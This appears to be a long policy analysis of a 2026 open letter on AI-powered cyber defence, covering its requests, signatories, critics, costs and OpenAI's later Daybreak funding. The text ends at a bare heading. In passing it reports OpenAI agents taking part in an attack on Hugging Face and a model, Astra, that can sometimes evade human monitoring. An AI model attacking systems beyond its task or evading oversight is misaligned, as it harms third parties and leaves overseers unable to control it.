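The signatories want the leaders of every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency that comes before everything except critical business. They ask organisations to repair the most dangerous weaknesses first, check that the repairs work, and set higher standards for the technology they buy or build, including code written by AI. They also recommend giving each user and program only the access it needs and protecting systems with several layers of defence. They suggest using cheaper AI models for routine checks and frontier models for the hardest problems. If a repair would interrupt an essential service, they want the organisation to add some other protection and test it. Organisations would pay for all this themselves unless a government or a company helped.

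The letter asks security companies and their technology partners to keep testing their defences against the latest AI and to make AI-powered tools "accessible" to operators of essential services. It also asks them to work with equipment manufacturers on repairs and interim advice, and to share what they learn about attackers. The letter does not mention prices, so "accessible" tools could still be expensive. It proposes three measures of progress: how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether repairs work. These would be more useful than counting software licences, but no signatory committed to publishing the figures.

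The letter asks frontier AI companies to provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help, especially to essential services that are short of money. It asks them to make it possible to trace what an AI agent does and who is responsible for it. They should also pay for authorised testing, report flaws privately to whoever can fix them, and share tools with the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software.

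Axios and Sophos each described a request that is missing from the text of the letter on OpenAI's website. Axios reported that the letter asks AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major cyber incidents. Sophos praised its call for people to remain responsible for important decisions as organisations automate more of their defence. Both may have seen an earlier draft. If so, the final version is vaguer, because it lacks the request Axios reported. After a major attack, anyone could have checked whether a company had given the victim its best model.

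### What governments would have to do

The part addressed to governments is six sentences and fewer than 100 words long. The signatories do not distinguish between countries, although a government with a large cyber agency would have to do very different things from one with none.

The request for coordination is the easiest to meet. It asks governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about threats, decide which risks matter most, and organise the response to incidents across borders. In practice, they would need staff who can receive a report from one company, remove confidential details and warn others within hours. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that US officials had already set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, under President Trump's June executive order, to share information about AI cyber threats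 with companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Union had gone further by making some reporting compulsory. Its NIS2 directive makes operators of essential services report serious incidents, and its Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The signatories do not ask for a legal duty to share information.

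Taxpayers would pay for the officials, and companies would pay the staff who work with them. One signatory, the non-profit Center for Internet Security, could gain directly. It runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives thousands of American public bodies threat intelligence and help with incidents. CISA stopped funding MS-ISAC in September 2025, so a government that took the request seriously might resume the funding. Security companies such as CrowdStrike also sell threat intelligence to governments.

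Funding cyber defence is harder. In the United States, Congress would have to vote the money, and a federal agency or the states would then distribute it. Somebody would also have to decide which services lack "the staff or budget to act". If grants were awarded on the quality of applications, they would tend to go to larger organisations that can afford to pay someone to write one. The agency would need staff to check the results, and Crellin noted that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by about a third in 2025. The signatories do not mention those cuts or ask the government to reverse them.

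National taxpayers would pay for this unless a government raised a levy on technology companies, which the signatories do not suggest. Much of the money would go to the kinds of company that signed. A hospital with a grant would probably buy software from a security company, advice from a consultancy such as Accenture, KPMG or PwC, and computing from a cloud provider. AI developers could be paid twice, by the hospital and by the security company whose product runs on their models. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* lists Accenture, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM as partners in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence service. All five signed the letter. OpenAI invites such partners to build its cyber models into the services they sell.

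The signatories also want governments to speed up trusted access programmes, "especially for critical infrastructure supply chains". Companies run these programmes and choose the members, but the request is probably addressed to governments because officials had been holding the companies back. The Trump administration had asked for limits on wider access to the most capable cyber tools, according to IDM's *NAB Joins Global Cyber Defence Call*, which cites Politico. A government could therefore meet much of this request at little public expense, by withdrawing an objection or approving users faster, and OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers.

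The main drawback of wider access would be a higher risk of criminal misuse. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 2,000 chance in a year of letting a criminal use its access, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 2.5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 2,000. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the organisations as independent.) Wider access may still be worth it, because 2,000 organisations can protect far more people than 50. But a government would need to know how well the companies vet and monitor users, and the signatories do not propose a standard.

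The signatories also want governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities capable defensive AI, authorised testing and hands-on support. In authorised testing, a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find out where a criminal could get in. The owner and the tester need a contract that defines which machines the tester may touch and who pays if one breaks. A government could buy licences and tests in bulk, give each organisation money to buy its own, or employ the testers itself. CISA, for example, has long scanned utilities' internet-facing systems for free. But the signatories want the help to come "through trusted security providers and partners", which favours private suppliers, including the dozens of security companies on the list. One practical argument for this is that those companies already have the staff, while CISA has lost many of its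 own. However, a government that always buys the help won't develop the expertise to judge its quality.

The letter's last request is only "Impose costs on attackers", which could mean arrests, sanctions, seizing stolen money or hacking the attackers in return. These differ greatly in risk, since a counterattack can hit the wrong computer or start a conflict with another state. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, is more specific. It wants lawful consequences for cybercriminals and restraint in offensive operations, and it rejects "hack back", in which private companies attack their attackers. Taxpayers would fund the police, intelligence officers and diplomats for any of these measures, and few signatories would earn much from them, apart from companies that help to identify attackers. The measures also have limits. That same week, the US Department of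 Justice said that hackers in China, where American police can't arrest them, had breached technology maintained by the Senate, NASA and the Federal Reserve.

### A small water utility takes up the offer

A week after the letter, OpenAI offered subsidised use of Daybreak to organisations such as small-town utilities with one part-time computer technician. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* lists water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks among the first recipients.

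The utility must first show OpenAI that it is a genuine defender working on its own systems. Daybreak has two tiers. Blue uses OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive tasks, and Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive work. A utility with one technician would probably start with Blue. It might also join a pilot run with MS-ISAC. The pilot combines access with guided training for public bodies and water systems in more than 40 states, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* adds that the partners will expand the pilot once they have a repeatable approach.

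The technician can then use Daybreak to review old code, examine suspicious activity, confirm which weaknesses are real, rank them by severity, and develop and test repairs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Suppose it finds 60 weaknesses, 12 of them serious. Eight of the serious ones are on office computers, and the technician fixes them in a week by installing updates and closing old accounts.

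The other four are in the controllers that run the pumps. Updating a controller means stopping a pump, which the utility can't do until a planned shutdown in the spring. In SiliconANGLE, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo says such work is slow because operators have to negotiate time for maintenance and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. The utility therefore follows the letter's advice for systems it can't repair. It disconnects the controllers from the internet, requires a second proof of identity from anyone who changes their settings, and hires a tester to try to get past both protections.

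The bill, in invented figures, looks like this:

| Item | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models | $15,000 | OpenAI's credit |
| Contractor to install and test protections | $25,000 | The utility |
| Technician's extra hours | $10,000 | The utility |
| Two replacement controllers | $40,000 | The utility |

OpenAI's credit covers $15,000 of the $90,000. If the government funds cyber defence as the signatories ask, taxpayers could cover the remaining $75,000. Otherwise the town's residents pay through their water bills, or the utility postpones the new controllers. The contractor may well work for a signatory or use a signatory's product.

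OpenAI wants organisations to use up the credit within about six months. After that, the utility has to pay for the models, find another subsidy or go back to working without them. The Next Web points out that the offer also puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment. By the time the credit runs out, the technician will have learned to work with those models, which will give OpenAI an advantage even over cheaper competitors. The offer may still be good for the utility, since the weaknesses on its office computers are gone and its pumps are harder for attackers to reach.

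### Who signed

OpenAI's list had 128 names on the day of release. Sorted by main business, they were:

| Sector | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 45 | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos |
| Banking, payments and insurance | 20 | Citi, Visa, Zurich |
| AI | 17 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face |
| Consulting and IT services | 11 | Accenture, KPMG, PwC |
| Cloud and networks | 10 | Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare |
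| Software | 9 | Adobe, SAP |
| Chips and hardware | 6 | AMD, Dell |
| Telecoms | 3 | Deutsche Telekom |
| Other | 7 | General Motors, Uber |

Some companies could go in more than one row. Security companies made up more than a third of the list. Together with the AI, consulting, cloud, software and hardware companies, they accounted for 98 of the 128 signatories, so about three quarters were in businesses that could supply a publicly funded defence programme. No hospital or water utility signed, although the signatories wanted governments to help those organisations first.

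News reports on 27 August put the number of signatories between 100 and 116. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reported more than 130 the next day, and CADE's *Major technology companies call for global push to strengthen cyber defence* reported more than 150 by 1 September. OpenAI invited others to apply but kept the right to approve each one, and it listed later signatories by name, without a logo.

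Meta and Nvidia were not among the signatories on 27 August, and there is no public sign that either joined later. The text contains no obvious reason for them not to sign. Both had signed the July letter in defence of open-weight models, and the August letter does not call for limits on those models. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed both letters. Meta and Nvidia may have disliked supporting a competitor's or a customer's initiative, or they may not have got round to signing.

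The letter calls for a "global surge" in cyber defence, but its signatories came mostly from the United States, with some large European companies. When IDM counted 127 signatories, National Australia Bank was the only one from Australia, and there were none from New Zealand.

Security companies were the most willing to explain why they signed. Sophos wrote that expertise has to reach organisations without large security teams, and in the same statement described its products and its partnerships with OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. TechInformed reported that 1Password, which makes a password manager, used the letter to promote products that give AI agents access to systems without revealing passwords.

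Banks, payment companies and insurers do not seem to have publicly explained why they signed. The closest thing to an explanation is an earlier letter from the industry's trade associations, the American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). In that May 2026 letter, they urged immediate federal action because AI was making it faster and cheaper to find weaknesses and was putting pressure on slow, labour-intensive repairs. *Tech Giants Call for Cybersecurity Consortium to Deal with AI Threats* (Grant, 2026) traces some of the industry's concern to Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of unknown critical flaws, including some in financial services.

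Insurers have a further motive, because they pay part of the bill when a hospital with cyber insurance is hacked, and public money for hospital security can reduce those claims. In 2024, Zurich and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan called for public and private action on cyber risk. Banks may also gain from better security at the suppliers and utilities they depend on. Most financial companies would buy AI-powered defence rather than sell it, so their support is somewhat better evidence of a real threat than a seller's would be.

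### What OpenAI had already asked for in April

Four months earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It has five parts: giving more defenders access to AI, coordinating with government and industry, protecting the most capable models, watching how customers use them, and helping ordinary people protect themselves. Much of the August letter repeats the first two parts.

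| Request or promise | OpenAI's plan, April | Joint letter, August |
|---|---|---|
| Wider trusted access for vetted defenders | Yes | Yes |
| Help for small hospitals and water utilities through intermediaries | Yes | Yes |
| Faster sharing of threat intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Public money for essential services | No | Yes |
| "Significant funding" from frontier AI companies | No | Yes |
| Traceable identities for AI agents | No | Yes |
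| Costs for attackers | No | Yes |
| Protection of AI models against theft | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal of access when users abuse it | Yes | No |

In April OpenAI wrote that small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not operate frontier cyber models themselves. It planned to reach them through managed security providers (companies that run other organisations' security for a fee), large security vendors, industry bodies and programmes supported by CISA. The August letter's phrase "trusted security providers and partners" describes much the same route. OpenAI also suggested that the government lead a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share threat information. Officials had created Gold Eagle by the time of the letter, which may be why its signatories asked governments to strengthen existing channels rather than create a new one.

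The most important addition to what OpenAI set out in April is the request for public money. In April OpenAI had mainly described what it would do itself and how it hoped to work with officials. Its competitors also publicly supported what had been OpenAI's own commercial strategy by signing the letter. OpenAI had criticised the idea of limiting powerful cyber models to "a very small number of approved partners", apparently with Anthropic's handling of Mythos in mind. In August Anthropic signed a call to expand trusted access faster, though the wording lets each company decide what access is responsible.

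The August letter omits commitments from the April plan, including some about the AI companies' own risks. In April, OpenAI promised tighter protection against theft by outsiders and employees, and said it would restrict or remove a customer's access if the danger grew. The letter asks nobody to guard against the theft of a frontier model, although a stolen model would give attackers the tool that the signatories fear.

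### What the text leaves out

The signatories want both governments and AI companies to pay for cyber defence, but they do not say how much, by when, or what share each should pay. Every signatory can therefore support the principle and expect somebody else to pay, as in the earlier example of two companies that both want hospitals protected. OpenAI announced three commitments of its own alongside the letter, including subsidised access to its cyber models (SecurityWeek, *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*), but these do not bind the other signatories.

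The letter also does not address liability. It does not specify whether the utility, the contractor or the model's developer should pay if an AI model writes a faulty repair that shuts down a water plant. Nor does it address the older question of whether software companies should compensate customers for insecure products. The signatories blame "insecure and unpatched software" for much of the danger, and several of them sell a great deal of software. They propose that buyers set higher standards. A water utility with one technician has little power to make a large software company meet those standards, whereas a liability law would give the company a reason to write safer software.

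Finally, the signatories propose no limit on the release of more capable models. They expect attacks to spread because models are improving, and some signatories are the companies improving them. A developer could, for instance, promise to give defenders a new model two months before everyone else, or to delay a release until the makers of widely used software had fixed the flaws the model found. Either promise would give defenders more time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* only a month earlier, so they accepted that the world might need extra time, but the August letter does not ask for it.

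## August and September 2026: how security professionals judged the cyber defence letter

Few security professionals disputed the forecast in OpenAI's August letter. They argued about who would profit from the letter, who should pay, and whether its advice would work in a water plant. Most who commented work for companies that sell security products or advice. The critics' employers are not on OpenAI's list of signatories, but several critics recommended the kind of product their employer sells.

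### The threat is real whoever names it

Diana Kelley is the chief information security officer of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. She told Alger (2026) in *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* that AI does not have to invent new kinds of attack to cause serious trouble. An agent that finds flaws people missed and combines known techniques at machine speed makes old weaknesses more dangerous. Sreekanti (2026) points out in *Collective Cyber Defense* that an organisation could survive a backlog of such weaknesses when exploiting them took attackers weeks of manual work. Sreekanti is the chief technology officer of Prophet Security, a signatory that sells AI agents to security teams.

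Aviv Nahum, chief executive of the startup Above Security, thinks defenders must assume that attackers will have extremely capable AI, because comparable models will soon be widely available. OpenAI's experience partly supports this view. In *The Defender's Window*, its president, Greg Brockman, says that the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in the year, and that others have since published open-weight models with such capabilities. If Nahum is right, slow vetting mainly delays defenders. Still, keeping a model from criminals for six months could be worthwhile if hospitals used that time to fix their systems.

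Representatives of likely victims had also described the danger before OpenAI did. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, called the Five Eyes agencies' June forecast "a clear and stark warning". On 18 August, *Cybersecurity is now an essential component of patient safety* (Paone, 2026) reported similar concerns from the association's president, Rick Pollack, who wrote that criminals were using AI to make fraudulent messages more convincing. The association works with Microsoft, a signatory, to help rural hospitals, but it has much less to gain than a software company from a general rise in security spending.

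The evidence from water utilities supports only part of the forecast. In the last week of July, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least a dozen states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. The attacks show that essential services are exposed, but not that AI was decisive.

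Supporters also argue that defenders can protect one another by sharing what they know. *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) gives the most concrete example. Specialists from the community that later produced SpecterOps published a tool called PowerView. It showed how an intruder could find powerful accounts and move through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. Defenders could repeat these steps on their own networks, see whether their alarms went off, and write better ones. The work led to BloodHound, which maps the chains of permissions an intruder could follow. Criminals could use the published techniques too, so sharing helped only those defenders who acted on them. SpecterOps sells software for closing such paths and, as Frank discloses, belongs to OpenAI's partner programme.

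Sharing a tested repair carries less risk and can save a lot of work. Suppose 500 utilities run the same pump controller and each needs 20 hours to test a repair, or 10,000 hours in total. If one utility publishes its results and the others need only two hours each to confirm them, the total falls to 1,018 hours. A utility with no specialist might still be unable to do the two-hour check.

### Who profits from the warning?

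Chris Hughes, Kelley's colleague and Noma's vice president of security strategy, expects widespread AI-enabled attacks. But he pointed out that many signatories are cloud providers, AI laboratories and security vendors, which earn more when businesses make security a priority. He saw a bit of "help me from myself" in AI developers' warnings about attacks by capable models.

Donald McFarlane, who sits on the advisory board of the security company Xcape, was more worried about public money. He told CPO Magazine that the proposal looked a little like "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry’s solution" (*“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*). If the signatories believe AI has created an urgent new risk, he expects them to put up substantial money of their own instead of asking taxpayers to fund another generation of products.

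The letter already partly addresses McFarlane's objection, since it asks frontier AI companies for "significant funding", and OpenAI pledged $1 billion a week later. The signatories also want every group they address, including security companies and technology partners, to help with "tools, funding, and hands-on support". But the specific requests to those companies do not mention money, and the companies could charge for the tools and help they provide, so the objection is stronger against them than against OpenAI.

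Wolfgang Goerlich, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS, said in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) that "not one hospital or water utility signed." The security blog flyingpenguin also found no governments among the signatories, and no specialists in industrial security such as Dragos or Claroty. The blogger concluded that OpenAI had either never asked the likely victims or had asked and found that they did not believe the forecast.

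Disbelief is unlikely, given what the hospital association had been saying all summer. Hospitals and local officials had also asked to be involved months before the letter. Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, complained that healthcare seemed absent from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders. He wanted health systems "at the table", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that in May, senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, asking to help test new models' cyber capabilities. OpenAI could probably have found a willing hospital or state if it had looked. The Center for Internet Security is the only signatory that plainly works on behalf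 of local governments.

The blogger goes too far in reading motives into other absences. Nine of the 17 companies named in April as members of OpenAI's trusted access programme signed, and the blogger says the other eight declined, without evidence that OpenAI invited them. The blogger is also wrong that sellers signed unanimously, because the post's own table lists Rapid7, Qualys and Tanium among the security vendors that did not. The post also promotes Wirken as an alternative, an open-source tool that lets an organisation choose its own AI model and keep control of its passwords and records.

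A better complaint in the same post is about evidence. F5, Capital One, TransUnion and Okta all signed the letter, and all have suffered serious breaches. Zurich and Marsh, which also signed, work in insurance, where companies hold data on losses. None of these companies' data accompanied the forecast. Publishing some would have been more convincing than adding a logo, partly because it would have embarrassed the companies.

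### Does the letter shift the blame?

Jake Williams, another IANS faculty member, saw a conflict of interest that has little to do with sales. He told CPO Magazine that the big AI laboratories had recently failed to contain their own agents, and that he suspected them of changing the story from "we screwed up" to a claim that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable. In one such failure, the Hugging Face attack, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, according to an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research that TechInformed describes. The letter does not mention the attack.

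John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, which sells software for repairing connected devices, suspected that the letter was an attempt to shift liability in advance from AI developers to the organisations about to be attacked. He compared a company that releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". He still thought the call for urgent action was right.

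The signatories wrote that decisive action could make the digital world "much more secure", so the text does not support the charge that they consider break-ins inevitable. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face attack the day before the letter, and Brockman discussed the attack in his own essay, so the company was not hiding it. The signatories also want AI agents to be traceable, which would make it easier to tell whose agent had caused harm.

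An open letter can't transfer legal liability, though a court might consider a public warning. A hospital that ignored the warning could look careless, but an AI developer that had predicted attacks within months would also find it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable.

Dana Simberkoff, AvePoint's chief risk, privacy and information security officer, said that before a company can responsibly test such systems against real infrastructure, it needs an independent review, a documented scope, technical barriers that keep the system within that scope, monitoring by a separate team and mandatory reporting. She also wants a liability model that does not leave an affected third party "carrying the risk". The signatories' call for "authorized testing" covers little of this. Her list is more useful than an argument about motives, because a developer can accept or reject each item.

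### Can industrial systems be repaired in time?

Gallagher's technical objection is more serious. He accepts that AI-driven attacks now move too fast for manual repair, but not that defenders of industrial systems have an advantage. In his view, finding a flaw is of little use if the repair takes months, and operators cannot speed up much without concrete plans and the money to carry them out.

He wants urgent funding and training for automated repair, which is his employer's business. Automation would help with thousands of cameras or door locks, but less with a pump that has to keep running. Hospitals have a similar problem. Edathumparampil said clinical systems have longer upgrade cycles because hospitals must keep them running.

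Summer Craze Fowler, also on the IANS faculty, doubted that access to AI models would help organisations without staff who know how to use them. AI models do not always behave the same way, so somebody has to build dependable controls around them. Fowler asked who would do that at a local water company. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that a small town's IT leader might also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson. Fowler proposed an "AI Defense Corps" of trained defenders, along with subsidised tools and programmes that help operators use them. The signatories call for training and practical help but do not explain where the trainers would come from.

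Defenders can benefit from a head start even if they can't repair everything. In June CISA ordered US federal agencies to rank flaws by four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Does CISA list the flaw as one that attackers already use?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control?

Agencies must fix the worst flaws within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in, while the least dangerous flaws can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. The order does not bind hospitals, but Clearwater, which sells security services to healthcare organisations, recommends that they adopt the order's logic in *Why Healthcare Can’t Wait to Rethink Patching and Incident Response*. It treats the letter as confirmation of the threat and tells hospitals to start with their own repairs and plans. It also advises them to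 rehearse for two or three incidents at once.

The hospital in the earlier example, with 300 weaknesses and 20 repairs a month, would need 15 months to repair them all. If only 40 of the weaknesses are both reachable from the internet and easy to attack automatically, it can repair those first, in two months. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password could still use the other 260, but the hospital would be much safer after those two months.

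That reply works better for hospital office systems than for industrial equipment, where even the most urgent repair may have to wait. The letter's advice for such cases is to add another protection and verify it. Gallagher is probably right that few utilities will clear their backlog within months, but many could disconnect a controller from the internet in that time.

### Basic protections or new tools first

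McFarlane does not want public money spent on putting "AI on top of insecure infrastructure". He would first spend it on taking industrial controllers off the public internet, securing remote access, dividing networks into separate parts, maintaining backups and making someone responsible for each system's security. Josh More of IANS similarly argued that replacing old systems and restricting users' privileges do more good than learning another security technology.

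Randolph Barr, chief information security officer of Cequence Security, also wants basic security to come first, but he mainly criticises companies that rush AI products to market. He says their engineers skip ordinary controls to meet launch dates, leaving the accounts and settings around an AI model so insecure that special protections for the model achieve little. He recommends that companies list where their AI agents operate and restrict the agents' permissions before using more of them.

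Good evidence supports putting basics first. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky write in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic cyber hygiene, and that the summer's attackers exploited this weakness. Brockman acknowledges that even the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied partly on leaked login details. Better password control would have closed one of the agents' routes, though it would not have stopped them from finding unknown flaws.

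The signatories disagree with little of this, since they also want organisations to start with the most dangerous weaknesses. Kelley gives much the same list as McFarlane and would use AI to help with it. IANS also suggests a modest first use for free access to AI models, which is to rank vulnerabilities for a small team that has no time to do it.

The disagreement is over what public money should buy. The letter's general request to "fund cyber defense" could cover a new controller or a backup system. But for hospitals and utilities, it specifically asks governments to provide defensive AI, testing and hands-on support. Its advice to replace insecure systems is addressed to every organisation and does not specify who should pay. A government that followed the wording closely could buy a utility an AI subscription and leave its pumps connected to the internet. McFarlane's order of spending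 is better for a utility with little money, except where an AI tool makes the basic work cheaper.

### Free help for towns that cannot pay

John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, which sells security testing and training, thought one recommendation, to share methods for detecting attacks and the traces that attackers leave, had "some teeth". He wanted the companies to go much further. Many of them earn billions from security customers, he said, so they could offer free feeds of threat data and provide some services free to municipalities that cannot afford them. He acknowledged that some already do.

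Some signatories have already given away security data and tools. In 2020 Sophos and ReversingLabs released 20 million files for research on detecting malware, and SpecterOps offers a free version of BloodHound. These mostly help people with the skill to use them. A town where the school nurse leads IT needs someone to monitor its network, which costs money every month.

Local governments have less help with cyber defence than they used to. StateScoop reported that CISA replaced its funding for MS-ISAC with grants, free tools and direct assistance, leaving state and local governments with more responsibility.

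A project that started before the letter shows how free services could work. In early August, DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer security experts, announced that it would pay security companies to protect water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, at no charge to the utilities (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). By November, the project and the National Rural Water Association were offering free monitoring and advice to utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

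The project supports Strand's claim that small utilities can get professional help without paying for it. But the security companies still charge for their work, and the organisers were seeking charitable grants to pay them. More than 90% of America's 50,000 community water systems are small enough to qualify. If monitoring each one cost $5,000 a year (an invented figure), monitoring 45,000 would cost $225 million a year. The group's founder said the federal government would ultimately have to step in, which is close to what the signatories want. Security companies could reduce the public bill by charging less, as Strand proposes.

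### Will anyone act without being forced to?

Hughes doubted that a letter could change much. He argued that businesses weigh security against revenue and the speed of a product launch, and will not put it first without enough pressure from the market or regulators. He thought the coming attacks might supply that pressure.

Others had argued for government compulsion before the letter. In Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier says that no industry in the past 150 years has improved safety or security without government force. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, blames vendors of defective software for much of the problem. The *Call to Action* compares software makers with car manufacturers, which are liable when brakes fail. The letter's signatories did not ask for liability, which would put pressure on several of them.

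Regulation is also difficult. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to strengthen water systems' security by reinterpreting existing rules, but gave up after opposition from the water sector and legal challenges. Kramer and his co-authors explain that the agency lacks clear authority to impose broad requirements and that many small utilities fall outside its reach. By 20 August, a week before the letter, support was growing for both stricter oversight and more money for utilities, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026), but the signatories asked governments only for the money.

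The Water Safety Shield Act, a Senate bill that Kramer and his co-authors describe, would both set tiered security standards and provide $600 million a year, or about $12,000 for each community water system if Congress divided the money equally. Without that money, a small utility fined for missing the standards could have less to spend on the repairs it needs. Liability or fines are better suited to large software companies, which can afford to make safer products.

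Sreekanti admitted that signing the letter "patches nothing on its own" but valued having more than 100 companies on record about how their own AI systems should behave. Customers can use that record when they negotiate a contract. A letter also takes days to publish, while a law can take years, and the signatories expect the attacks within months. That is a good reason to publish an appeal first, but it does not explain why the signatories did not ask for rules.

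### Which objections can later conduct settle?

Several of these disputes concern what companies and governments will do, so evidence could settle them, at least in part.

| Objection | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories will leave the bill to taxpayers | They offer discounts and trials while collecting public contracts | They publish what they have spent on hospitals and utilities |
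| Industrial repairs are too slow | Utilities with AI tools and funding still take months to close urgent flaws | Those utilities repair or isolate the affected systems within weeks |
| New tools will displace basic protections | Grants buy AI while controllers stay on the internet | Grants pay first for secure access, separate networks and backups |
| Small towns will not get free help | Free offers expire and monitoring stops | Companies keep protecting towns that cannot pay |
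| Appeals fail without rules | Signatories repair known flaws no faster than before | They speed up before any new law or major attack |

The last test is the hardest to apply because attacks are already putting pressure on companies. A signatory that speeds up its repairs may be responding to the attacks rather than to the letter.

OpenAI's later conduct cannot settle whether it wanted to protect hospitals, win customers or draw attention away from its own failures, because an action such as subsidising a model for a water utility serves all three purposes. The accusation about liability is slightly easier to investigate, because a signatory might lobby against a law that made AI developers pay for damage. Such lobbying would show that the company wanted to avoid paying, but not that it signed the letter for that reason.

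## August to December 2026: what signatories and governments did about cyber defence

On 3 September 2026, a week after the letter, OpenAI launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders and committed $1 billion to it. This was its part of the "significant funding" that the signatories wanted from frontier AI companies. No government appears to have responded to the letter with new money. The US government was already carrying out a June executive order that covered much of what the signatories wanted, while CISA was ending some of its free help for essential services.

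### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment consists of training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to Daybreak's models and products. OpenAI did not specify how much would go to each, and it promised no cash to any utility or town. Elsewhere in the announcement, it described the whole sum as subsidised access. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called it an offer of AI credits. Most of it is therefore probably credit that recipients can spend only on OpenAI's products.

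State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, non-profits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply. OpenAI does not name hospitals in its list of priorities, although the August letter put them first among the services at risk. A hospital could still apply as an operator of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI wants recipients to use up the $1 billion in about six months, by early March 2027, which will be difficult if they are small. If each used $15,000 of credit, the invented figure for the water utility in the earlier example, there would be enough for almost 67,000 organisations, more than all the community water systems in America. Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces when OpenAI made the commitment, and an equal split would give each $500,000. To meet its target, OpenAI would have to approve tens of thousands of small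 organisations or let some large ones use a great deal. A state government with millions of lines of old code could easily use that much, but a town with one part-time technician could not. The total used will therefore be a poor measure of how much help small towns got.

The commitment will also cost OpenAI less than $1 billion. For illustration, if organisations used 30% of it and each dollar of access cost OpenAI 40 cents to provide (both percentages are invented), OpenAI would spend $120 million, and some of the recipients would become paying customers. Even so, the commitment is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because it has a figure and a date, and anyone can ask in March what became of it.

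The help that OpenAI has described in detail is much smaller. After the summer's attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access to Daybreak and technical assistance. OpenAI reports that teams used this help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that they worked, while the water kept running. If that experience is typical, Gallagher was too pessimistic about how long industrial repairs take. But OpenAI did not disclose how many utilities took part, or whether they repaired pump controllers or only ordinary computers. No public total exists for the credit organisations have used since September, or for the weaknesses they have repaired with it.

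OpenAI has also begun to offer Daybreak abroad. On 23 September it announced that it would let Ukraine's government use Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector.

OpenAI had its own reasons to make a large and visible promise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted that the company had faced more scrutiny since its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also covered the launch of Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, which can sometimes evade human monitoring. A company under this scrutiny benefits from being seen to help water utilities, even if it also has other motives.

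OpenAI had also begun some of its work before it published the letter. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), dated 10 August, announced an expansion of its partner programme. Partners use OpenAI's cyber models on their customers' systems but may not pass the models on. A hospital that hires a partner, for example, gets a list of flaws and some repairs but never handles the model. This lowers the risk of misuse, since OpenAI has to vet only the partner, but it also leaves the hospital dependent on the partner for future work.

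### When a defender loses access

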